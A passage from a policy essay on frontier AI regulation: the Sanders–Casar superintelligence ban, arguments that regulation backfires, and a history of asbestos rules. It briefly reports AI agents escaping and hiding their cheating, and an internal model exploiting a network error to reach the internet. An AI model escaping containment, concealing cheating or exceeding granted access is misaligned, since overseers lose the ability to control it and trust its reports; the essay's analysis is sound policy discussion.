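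Sanders cited the Hugging Face incident when announcing the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that over a thousand agents had escaped and that they had tried to hide their cheating. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain have also sought a ban.

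### Does the argument need an imminent catastrophe?

Yudkowsky's version of the argument assumes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that it might arrive before anyone recognises the last safe moment to stop. Barnett's assumes only that a government might someday want to stop and that nobody can tell when stopping will become impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do, so a government could lose the ability to stop and find out only afterwards.

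Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 5% chance each year of losing the option to stop development. The chance that it loses the option within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If there is also an independent 20% chance that it will want to use the option by then, the chance that it will want to stop development but be unable to is about 8%. Keeping the option open for those ten years is worthwhile if the harm from lacking it when needed would be more than about 12 times the burden of preserving it. This reasoning does not depend on a forecast of catastrophe next year. The two chances are probably not independent, and the likely link between them raises the risk, because a model that automates AI research could both alarm a government and remove its ability to respond.

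This is a good argument for the cheaper measures that Barnett recommends. They include locating existing AI chips, building tamper-resistant location trackers into new ones, keeping chip production concentrated and making developers report dangerous capabilities. Barnett describes these measures as infrastructure for a possible halt and says they would cost relatively little today.

However, the less burdensome measures mostly protect against the hardware failures, and Barnett rates none of those as almost impossible to reverse. Knowing where every chip is does not prevent algorithmic progress or stop a company from training a dangerous model in a registered data centre. Preventing either would mean restricting research or training now. So uncertainty alone justifies preparing to stop, but actually stopping also requires judging that the next model has a serious chance of making a later stop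 impossible.

### Thin evidence and uncertain definitions

Critics dispute that judgement. Lawfare calls the central thesis of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, unproven and says it depends on three open questions. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, which opposes an earlier call by Sanders for a moratorium, argues that new technology raises productivity and that halting investment would mean choosing decline. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Washington and Beijing, declined to endorse the September bill and asked for a more measured approach.

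Barnett's plan would limit disruption by leaving existing models in use, but the Sanders–Casar bill might ban them. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, points to the bill's list of six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which implies that the bill would ban products already in use. Criminal penalties would also apply to reckless violations, so a company could not rely on having meant no harm.

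The definition of superintelligence is also broad. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower bar than the vast superiority that worries Yudkowsky.

A supporter could reply that this breadth is deliberate, because a ban that took effect only once superintelligence arrived would come too late. That argument has merit, but a supporter who makes it can no longer claim that a ban would affect only exotic future systems. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. The September bill uses that term once without defining it, so the narrower bill would need its own definition.

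Lawmakers can define a ban by computing power or by capability, but both definitions are imperfect. A limit on computing power applies before training starts, and inspectors can measure compliance, but algorithmic progress weakens the limit over time. Algorithmic progress does not weaken a capability limit in the same way, but nobody can be sure that a model exceeds the limit until the model exists, which on Barnett's account may be too late. Requiring approval of development plans would help only if officials could predict a model's abilities from the plan. A workable law would probably use both limits and leave a wide margin for error, which would mean forbidding some harmless models.

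### The need for other countries

Even the ban's strongest advocates agree with the objection that one country cannot stop development alone. Barnett says that restraint must be global and verifiable, because states will accept a long pause only if they are confident their rivals are pausing too. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements an aim of US policy, and its sponsors want export controls to help, but the domestic pause would not wait for either.

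An American pause would still have a large effect, since most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. But the pause might not last long enough to matter, because the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only three to eight months behind the frontier, and developers elsewhere could use a longer pause to catch up and move ahead. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", a view that makes a voluntary delay unlikely.

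In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other's inspectors onto missile sites despite deep distrust. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would agree to anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe. In such a negotiation, the United States could hardly promise China a halt that it had no legal power to impose on its own companies. A domestic power to stop development would therefore be useful even to people who believe that only a treaty can work.

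## The case that regulating frontier developers backfires

People who want more scrutiny and people who want governments to have the power to stop developers both assume that governments would use the extra knowledge and authority to make AI safer. Opponents of regulation doubt this. Some take the danger of catastrophe seriously but expect governments to make it worse. Others think that catastrophe is unlikely or that existing law can handle most harms, so the burdens of new rules would outweigh their benefits.

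*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) defines a backfire as a rule that leaves a product less safe than it would have been with no rule. A rule that is merely expensive and useless does not meet this definition. Among opponents of regulation, only those who fear catastrophe claim that it backfires in this sense.

### Why a government might make things worse

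Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that officials get little reward for preventing a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after the next election. They do get rewarded for military strength and for favours to well-organised groups. Tabarrok agrees that competition may push companies to move too fast, but wants a reason to believe government intervention would help before giving governments more control.

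One commenter replied that companies are no better because they care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil in the final season, because doing so would lower the farm's sale price. That incentive covers damage a buyer would notice but not damage to the neighbours, and an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no part of the company.

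Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters already know regulation often goes badly. He compared it to surgery, which also often goes badly but makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought that people who put the chance of doom at 10% might no longer be natural allies of people who put it above 80%. He feared that governments could be worse than companies at making AI do what people intend, or that strict controls could lead to totalitarianism.

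Invented numbers show how much depends on the starting estimate. Suppose a rule removes a quarter of the risk if officials implement it well, but adds five percentage points if they implement it badly. If the risk without the rule is *p*, the rule is worth having when its chance of going well exceeds

0.05 / (0.05 + *p*/4).

That is 20% for someone who starts at 80% and 67% for someone who starts at 10%. They could agree completely about how competent governments are and still disagree about the rule.

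### Rules aimed at the wrong hazard

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes its case through short stories about an imaginary agency that approves AI models. In one, a safety researcher called Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. The agency is withholding approval because the model has become slightly worse at recognising some faces, such as those with tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice has investigated her suspicion for two months without finding anything, so her manager orders her to work only on the face recognition problem or lose her job. In the story, the rule makes the company less safe by diverting Alice from the search for dangerous abilities.

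*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, whose author has since partly changed their mind, describes a subtler version in which lawmakers worry only about jailbreaks and help with biological weapons. Companies spend billions of dollars fixing both problems and keep building more powerful models, until one of those models pursues goals of its own.

A rule that prevents help with biological weapons reduces a real catastrophic risk even if it does nothing about loss of control. It backfires only if it diverts effort or political will from a greater danger. A commenter said that even flawed rules can establish AI as an industry that needs oversight. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is puzzled by writers who say they want laws against catastrophic AI risk but oppose the actual bills.

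A rule can also target the wrong company. Laufer and colleagues model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for, say, hospitals. The developer brings the system to safety level β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue:

- developer's profit = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²
- specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

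Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the costs. Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. With no rule, the developer stops at a safety level of 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Suppose a law requires the specialist to reach 0.49. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist can do all of it and still make a tiny profit. The developer therefore does none, earns 0.245, and the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and a minimum just above 0.375 makes the product about a quarter less safe than it would be with no rule.

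In the model, the solution is to regulate both companies. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies would not reach this outcome voluntarily, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by stopping short of 1.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a different model and finds that safety rules for finished products do not reduce companies' total investment in safety, assuming perfect enforcement. Such results therefore depend on how the modellers set up the market. The assumption that customers pay for safety is also doubtful when most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to them.

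### Rules that outlive their reasons

In Alice's story, Congress wrote the standards before an invention made them obsolete, and everyone involved knows they are obsolete. Tabarrok's real example is the National Environmental Policy Act, one of a series of laws that American environmentalists won around 1970. It requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, the law now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels because some oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack.

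*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* explains how AI rules could become stuck in the same way. Lawmakers might agree to delay the economic benefits of AI until companies have fixed jailbreaks. If advocates then ask for a longer delay because of extinction risk, which they had not mentioned before, they will look dishonest. By then, officials and companies will also have organised their work around the original rule.

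In the environmental example, a law obstructed a goal that became more important later, but the environment may still be better off for having the laws of that period, which include the Clean Air Act. Legislators could give AI rules an expiry date, but good rules could then lapse too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently later.

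Kokotajlo's minimal proposal is that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and justify their claims about those systems' goals and limits. He does not want more regulation in general, but Tabarrok replied that even narrow campaigns have side effects, because fear of AI can support all sorts of bad policies. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Side effects like this are a reason to state the hazard plainly in a bill, as SB 53 does.

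### Making dangerous capabilities attractive

A government that is told that a model could break into any computer may decide it wants the model. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* predicts that intelligence agencies will hear the points about capability ten times louder than those about danger. Tabarrok cites nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian use but raced one another to build weapons. Regulating private AI could similarly slow useful applications without restricting military ones. SB 53, for example, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

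A reply to *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful* argues that what a few campaigners said mattered little once ChatGPT existed. Governments had not tried to train their own leading models, probably because they could not keep up with private companies, so their interest had little effect on the pace at the frontier. The worry is also weaker now, because President Trump already talks of winning superintelligence and would not need a disclosure law to learn that AI is powerful. It remains most credible for secret pre-release testing, which could show an intelligence agency a new hacking ability before anyone has fixed the flaws it exploits.

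### Driving work out of reach

In another story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a frightening hit film leads the United States to shut down its AI laboratories, and some of their researchers move to India and Australia. One to four years later, the technology is back where it was, but the work is more scattered and done in countries that care less about safety. The author considers this exact sequence unlikely but thinks something like it could happen if fear drives policy.

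Milder rules could have a similar but smaller effect. A commenter on *Slowing down AI progress* argued that careful companies are the most likely to comply, so rules slow them more than their rivals. Losing a lead may be especially harmful because safety research probably becomes more productive as the most dangerous systems get closer, and a company with a shorter lead has less time to do that research.

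How much a rule shrinks the leading developers' advantage depends on its form. If it slows their research by a tenth but not their rivals', a four-month lead shrinks by about 1.2 months a year and disappears in a little over three years. A six-week test before each release delays the public versions by six weeks but doesn't have to slow research. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a much better argument against a national pause than against testing or disclosure. Moving to escape a rule is also harder for a company that needs tens of thousands of chips than for its researchers.

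In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against removing safeguards to stay ahead, because a race without them endangers all the competitors, including the winner.

### A false sense of safety

Official approval may lead people to drop precautions they would otherwise take. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the administration's reported decision not to publish its updated rules for voluntary testing. Outsiders cannot learn who the testers are, what criteria they use or whether they are competent. Londoño also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage after the government had approved its model.

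Private testers can mislead people too. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of the credit rating agencies, which took money from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many shaky mortgage investments before the financial crisis. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and has long tested how products fail.

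Both complaints are about bad testing, and the alternative is often to rely on the developer's own claims, which can also reassure people falsely. Testers can reduce the danger by publishing their criteria and saying what they did not test. Londoño accepts that testers should withhold details that would help an attacker.

### Who gains from capture

The theory of regulatory capture explains why rules may end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does.

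Regulation can favor companies at the public's expense because each company has far more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a loophole is worth $200 million to each of five companies and costs 300 million people $10 each. The public loses $3 billion, three times what the companies gain. But each company has good reason to spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $10. Officials therefore hear mostly from the companies, and the loophole can survive even without bribery. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, AI makes this problem worse because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise.

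Regulatory capture can make rules too strict for outsiders. In one story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an agency repeatedly refuses computing power for a harmless study of how models work, but approves it for big laboratories and defence contractors, using forms designed around their needs. In another, a licensing law shuts out the useful open models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies, whose profits double.

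Capture can also make rules too lenient for insiders. Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI partly because he feared that testing requirements would turn into a pause that exempted the large companies it was most needed for. He finds a simple pause appealing partly because companies would find it harder to bend than a complicated rule.

The theory describes a tendency, and diffuse interests sometimes win. Tabarrok acknowledges that the environmental laws did not clearly serve any existing government incentive and often got in the government's way. A company's support for a rule also does not prove capture. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies have a legitimate reason to want regulation, because it assures each company that the other will do its share. Without a regulator, companies already make the decisions that capture would let them influence.

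### What aviation shows

A regulator can be slow, expensive and partly captured and still save many lives. Aviation is the best example. Its rules are burdensome, favour established manufacturers and rely heavily on those manufacturers' expertise. American regulators left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Yet flying is very safe, and few people believe it would be safer without regulation.

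The comparison with aviation may not transfer to AI, because people largely agree about what a safe flight is, whereas AI experts disagree about whether current methods will level off harmlessly or produce systems that kill everyone. A rule written before that dispute is settled may just enforce the opinion of whichever side prevailed at the time. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* also explains that aviation rules developed over decades, starting with standards that airlines adopted voluntarily. Investigators could study each crash and correct the rules before the next one. Aviation is therefore a fair model for security failures and smaller AI accidents, but a poor one for a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct the rules afterward.

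### The view that existing law is enough

Critics who see little risk of catastrophe make a different case. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that government vetting of models leads to regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Londoño considers the informal American system of 2026 even worse than formal vetting by an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which has to decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Londoño asks Congress for a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

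Cato's October analyses develop this position:

- *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech.
- *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) says that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the costly patchwork of state laws.
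- *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the companies' voluntary accord with the White House "in many ways a positive step", although Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets them define their own oversight.

These arguments are mainly about cost, liberty and the rule of law. Supporters of a power to stop developers should take them seriously, since officials could use a vaguely defined power against a company whose politics they dislike. These arguments are reasons to prefer a carefully written statute to improvised pressure, but they give little reason to think that regulation would make a catastrophe more likely.

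Lorica, who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, would by default apply existing laws to AI within each industry. But he accepts much of what supporters of scrutiny want, and favours security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, protection for whistleblowers, and independent evaluators with access to unreleased systems. He also finds short delays for safety tests reasonable. He cites a September 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error to get limited internet access, and the company then paused some training.

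His doubts are mostly about stronger measures. Lawmakers drafting a ban on recursive self-improvement would have to decide whether using a coding agent to improve a training system counts. Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research, but public use may not show what the model would do with access to the company's training systems. Insurers have little past data for pricing the risks.

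Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, also considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but thinks frontier development is much harder to police because inspectors cannot easily verify compliance. However, rules on use miss the dangers inside a company that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak safety rule backfires when it applies only to the businesses that adapt an AI model.

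### How to tell whether a rule has backfired

To show that a rule backfired, critics would need evidence that risk was higher than it would have been without the rule. High costs, slow approvals and complaints from companies would not be enough. The evidence would differ for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong hazard | Safety staff spend less time looking for dangerous abilities, and miss more of them, than staff at similar companies outside the rule |
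| Outdated rule | A model passes the required test, then shows a danger that a test the company dropped to comply would have caught |
| Attraction to capabilities | Budget papers or testimony trace a new weapons programme to information the rule produced |
| Work moving away | Researchers and computing power move to less careful developers faster than they did before the rule |
| False sense of safety | Customers drop their own checks after an official approval, and the model fails in a way those checks would have caught |
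| Capture | The rule keeps out safer competitors or replaces stricter precautions that companies were already taking |

SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below that line, much as Johnson did with OSHA's press releases. However, there may be too few frontier developers for a reliable result. Counting incidents before and after the law would be easier but more misleading, because a new duty to report them would raise the number even if the models had become safer.

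## How the hazards of asbestos and PTFE were recognised and regulated

The dispute over scrutiny is partly about how companies and governments behave when a profitable product turns out to be dangerous. Asbestos and the non-stick polymer PTFE are two well-documented cases, and essays such as *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compare AI with such materials. In both cases the regulatory lag, the time between the first usable evidence of a hazard and a binding rule against it taking effect, lasted decades. The reasons differed. Factory inspectors could see asbestos dust and the sick people who breathed it, whereas most of the early evidence against PFOA, a chemical used to make PTFE, was in company files.

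### Britain's first asbestos rules

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and fire. Mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Mines in other countries later supplied blue and brown asbestos.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos work was damaging people's lungs. The government's medical inspector had put the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Other women inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910. According to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, officials ignored these reports, which nobody had refuted.

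The government received another warning in 1906, when a London doctor, Montague Murray, told an official inquiry about a 33-year-old patient who had worked for ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory. The man had said that ten people worked there when he arrived and that he was the only one still alive. Nobody checked his story or examined the factory's surviving workers. Murray also said that factories were now more careful about dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and that report had as little effect.

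The Factory Department pressed for exhaust ventilation after experiments on rats in 1911, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A reasonable suspicion of harm was enough for the insurers, because they would have had to pay the claims if they had wrongly assumed the work was safe.

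Deaths and medical reports in the 1920s led the British government to order a survey of asbestos workers. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 of them and published the results in 1930. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nobody employed for less than four years had it, but 66% of those employed for 20 years or more did. Such a large increase with longer exposure is unlikely to be due to chance. The true rate was probably higher, since the survey covered only people still well enough to work.

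Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, along with medical checks and compensation. Proof had come 32 years after Deane's warning, and the regulations followed a year later. Gee and Greenberg think surveys of this kind were already possible around 1900, so most of the delay came from a failure to follow up the warnings.

The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect people who installed or removed asbestos. Inspectors also rarely enforced them, bringing just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

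### Cancers that took decades to appear

During the 1930s, doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in asbestos workers. The German researchers Nordmann and Sorge produced lung tumours in mice by making them inhale chrysotile asbestos, and in 1943 Germany began compensating workers who had both asbestosis and lung cancer, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*.

In Britain, the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll in 1953 to study deaths at its Rochdale factory. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in places where they were likely to breathe asbestos, and compared their deaths with the number expected from national death rates. Thirty-nine of the men had died, against an expected 15.4, including 11 from lung cancer, against an expected 0.8. Turner's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.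 The British government took about another 30 years to make lung cancer from asbestos eligible for compensation, and then only if the worker also had asbestosis.

Smoking made it harder to establish who had been harmed by asbestos, because many workers who died had been exposed to both. In later studies, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five and smoking alone by about ten, but together they multiplied it by more than 50.

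Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, gave much clearer evidence because it is very rare in people never exposed to asbestos. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases in South Africa, all but one in patients who had probably been exposed to blue asbestos. Gee and Greenberg give a larger count of 47 cases, all but two with exposure. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed enough to cause the disease.

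Newhouse and Thompson (1965) tested the link between asbestos and mesothelioma by comparing patients at the London Hospital. Of 76 people with mesothelioma whose histories they could reconstruct, 40 had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of 76 patients with other diseases. About a third of the mesothelioma patients with no such exposure had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

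In the United States, Irving Selikoff noticed that 15 of 17 patients from one asbestos plant had asbestos diseases. The company refused him access to its records, so he used a trade union's records to study insulation workers, who used asbestos products rather than making them. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 (86%) had asbestosis, and the group's lung cancer rate was seven times normal. The findings, published in 1964, showed how much the British rules had missed by concentrating on factories. Julian Peto, who studies asbestos cancers, later called the research focus on factories a "stupid mistake".

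The slow onset of these diseases also gave companies an answer to each new study. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure and mesothelioma about 40 years after. If a factory reduced its dust in 1940, a study published in 1955 would mostly measure harm from the earlier, dustier air. Managers could say that conditions had improved since then, and nobody could disprove it until decades later, when conditions would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had made a similar argument in 1906.

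People also drew false comfort from healthy survivors. Workers at British asbestos plants in the 1980s pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party, overlooking those who had died of asbestos disease.

### What asbestos companies knew and withheld

Lawsuits exposed many contradictions between what asbestos companies said and what they did. The industry tried to stop Doll's paper and had two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. Cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes, although many American oil refineries insulated with mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s. Turner Brothers' annual profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965. The company paid the widows of workers with asbestosis sums such as £1 a week, under arrangements largely unchanged since the 1930s.

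This secrecy delayed the evidence on cancer, but it does not explain most of the lag. The evidence on asbestosis was public from 1930, on lung cancer from 1955 and on mesothelioma from 1960, yet Britain still used asbestos for almost 40 years after 1960.

Concealment did not serve the companies well in the long run. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to handle the claims against it. A former director later argued that research, warnings and strict dust control would have saved lives and probably the company's shareholders too.

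### The British and European bans

Britain updated its asbestos rules in 1969 and began phasing in a limit of two fibres per millilitre of factory air. The limit did not account for cancer, and Peto later calculated that even asbestosis would affect about one in ten workers exposed to that level.

Journalists and campaigners did more than new science to bring about the next improvements. Television programmes in 1971 and 1975 showed conditions at the Acre Mill factory in Yorkshire. A local member of Parliament then complained that inspectors were not enforcing the law, and a critical official report led to a government inquiry. In 1979 the inquiry recommended lower limits and a ban on blue asbestos, but the government acted only after another documentary in 1982. The programme followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after a few months' work at the same mill. Doll criticised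 the programme as emotional and unscientific.

Britain adopted a ban on all forms of asbestos in 1998, which took effect in 1999. The European Union adopted its own in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to carry it out. Canada, a major exporter, challenged the French and EU bans at the World Trade Organization and lost on appeal in 2001. The appeal judges accepted that a government may act on a respected minority scientific opinion and does not have to put a number on the risk. They also doubted that "controlled use" could protect people such as builders and brake mechanics.

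Lower exposure seems to have saved lives in Britain. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* gives a mesothelioma death rate up to age 50 of 184 per million for men born in 1940–44 and 35 per million for men born in 1960–64. Most of the younger group's working years before 50 came before the full ban, so earlier restrictions and the move to other materials probably account for much of the fall.

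A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 people, compared with 52,600 expected victims between 1969 and 2030. The study was done for Greenpeace and its totals depend on long forecasts, but 1965 is a reasonable date to test because experts had accepted by then that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

### The American ban

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review new chemicals before companies could sell them. Tens of thousands of existing chemicals, including asbestos, stayed on the market without safety testing. The EPA could ban one of them only if it found that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". It also had to consider the cost and use the least burdensome adequate remedy.

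The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering asbestos rules and issued a near-total ban in July 1989. Supporters of the agency later described this as ten years of analysis. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used the agency's archives to show that nearly seven of those years went on other things:

- From 1981 to 1983, under the Reagan administration, the EPA stopped work on a rule and tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry.
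- In 1984 the EPA sent two draft rules to the White House budget office, which was supposed to review them within 60 days. After lobbying by the industry and the Canadian embassy, the budget office held them for nearly two years. It insisted that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, should deal with asbestos. The EPA published a new proposal in January 1986, after Congress investigated the delay.
- Hearings, comments and revisions took nearly three more years. The EPA heard 25 groups and made its officials available for nine days of cross-examination, partly to protect the rule from a legal challenge.

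The delay also made the ban harder to justify. OSHA issued a stricter workplace standard that relied heavily on masks. The EPA assumed that employers would comply, even though nearly two-thirds of exposed workers were in workplaces too small for OSHA to inspect. Several asbestos products also left the market. As a result, the EPA expected each version of the rule to prevent fewer cancers than the one before.

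| Version of the rule | Cancers the EPA expected to prevent | Estimated cost | Cost per cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 drafts | 2,279 (all fatal) | $1.9 billion | $0.8 million |
| 1986 proposal | 1,000 | $1.9 billion | $1.9 million |
| 1989 final rule | 120–202 | about $450 million | $2.2–3.8 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the EPA probably discounted future costs at 10% a year in the first two versions and at 3% in the last. All three versions left out a great deal. The EPA did not estimate deaths among the general public or from several other asbestos diseases, and its 1989 analysis stopped at the year 2000, although companies might have gone on making asbestos products for decades. EPA staff also objected to putting a monetary value on lives.

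The choice of discount rate mattered enormously for a disease with such a long delay. If preventing a death is worth $3.7 million today, the middle of the range the EPA recommended at the time, preventing one 30 years from now is worth

3.7 / 1.03^30 ≈ $1.5 million at 3% a year, or 3.7 / 1.10^30 ≈ $0.2 million at 10%.

Rothschild recalculated the 1984 figures, adding the worker diseases they had omitted and some deaths among the public. At a 3% discount rate, the rule's benefits were $7.5 billion and its costs were $5.8 billion. At the 10% rate the White House wanted, the costs of $1.9 billion exceeded the benefits of $1.4 billion.

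### Why the court struck it down

Asbestos companies challenged the ban in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Judge Jerry Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel of three, which threw out most of the rule on 18 October 1991. It had two main objections:

1. The EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing. Under TSCA it had to work out how many lives milder rules would save, and at what cost, and show that they would not do the job.
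2. The EPA had leaned too heavily on benefits that it had not quantified. Such benefits could tip a close case, the court said, but the agency could not use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost.

The judges also found fault with the agency's procedures. They did not rule that asbestos was safe.

In a short clarification the following month, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), the Fifth Circuit let the EPA keep the ban only for old products that were no longer being made, imported or processed in the United States on 12 July 1989. The ban therefore stopped abandoned products from returning to the market but did not affect those still in trade.

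Many people concluded that TSCA was hopeless if it could not stop asbestos. Rothschild instead blames White House interference and the EPA's poor accounting, and argues that a better analysis could have justified the ban. That is plausible for the 1984 version but less certain for the final rule, because valuing the 202 cancers gives only about $330 million, so the case for the ban depends on adding deaths the EPA had not counted. The best available figures for the general public came from a National Academy of Sciences report that warned against treating them as definitive.

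The court had sent the rule back for reconsideration, so the EPA could have tried again with better evidence. It never did, and for decades it did not try to ban any other existing chemical under the same section.

### The chrysotile rule of 2024

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2016. The EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and it has deadlines. According to *Deregulating Safety*, the agency had three years to evaluate asbestos and two more to act if it found an unreasonable risk. In return, Republicans obtained wider federal power to override state chemical laws.

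The EPA's 2024 rule bans chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still import and use. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell lists the affected uses, which include diaphragms for making chlorine, sheet gaskets in chemical plants, and some brakes and other friction products.

Companies and health groups both sued, again in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA, under new leadership, said it would rewrite the rule, but it dropped the plan the following month, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported. The Trump administration then defended the Biden-era rule in court on 1 June 2026. *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) reports that industry lawyers called the rule too strict, while health groups and unions called it too weak. The judges asked only whether any challenger had the right to sue.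 They wanted evidence of concrete injury, and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026) responded by asking to file four declarations. The case remained undecided after the hearing. If no challenger proves a right to sue, the rule will survive without a decision on whether the EPA justified it.

### PTFE and the chemical used to make it

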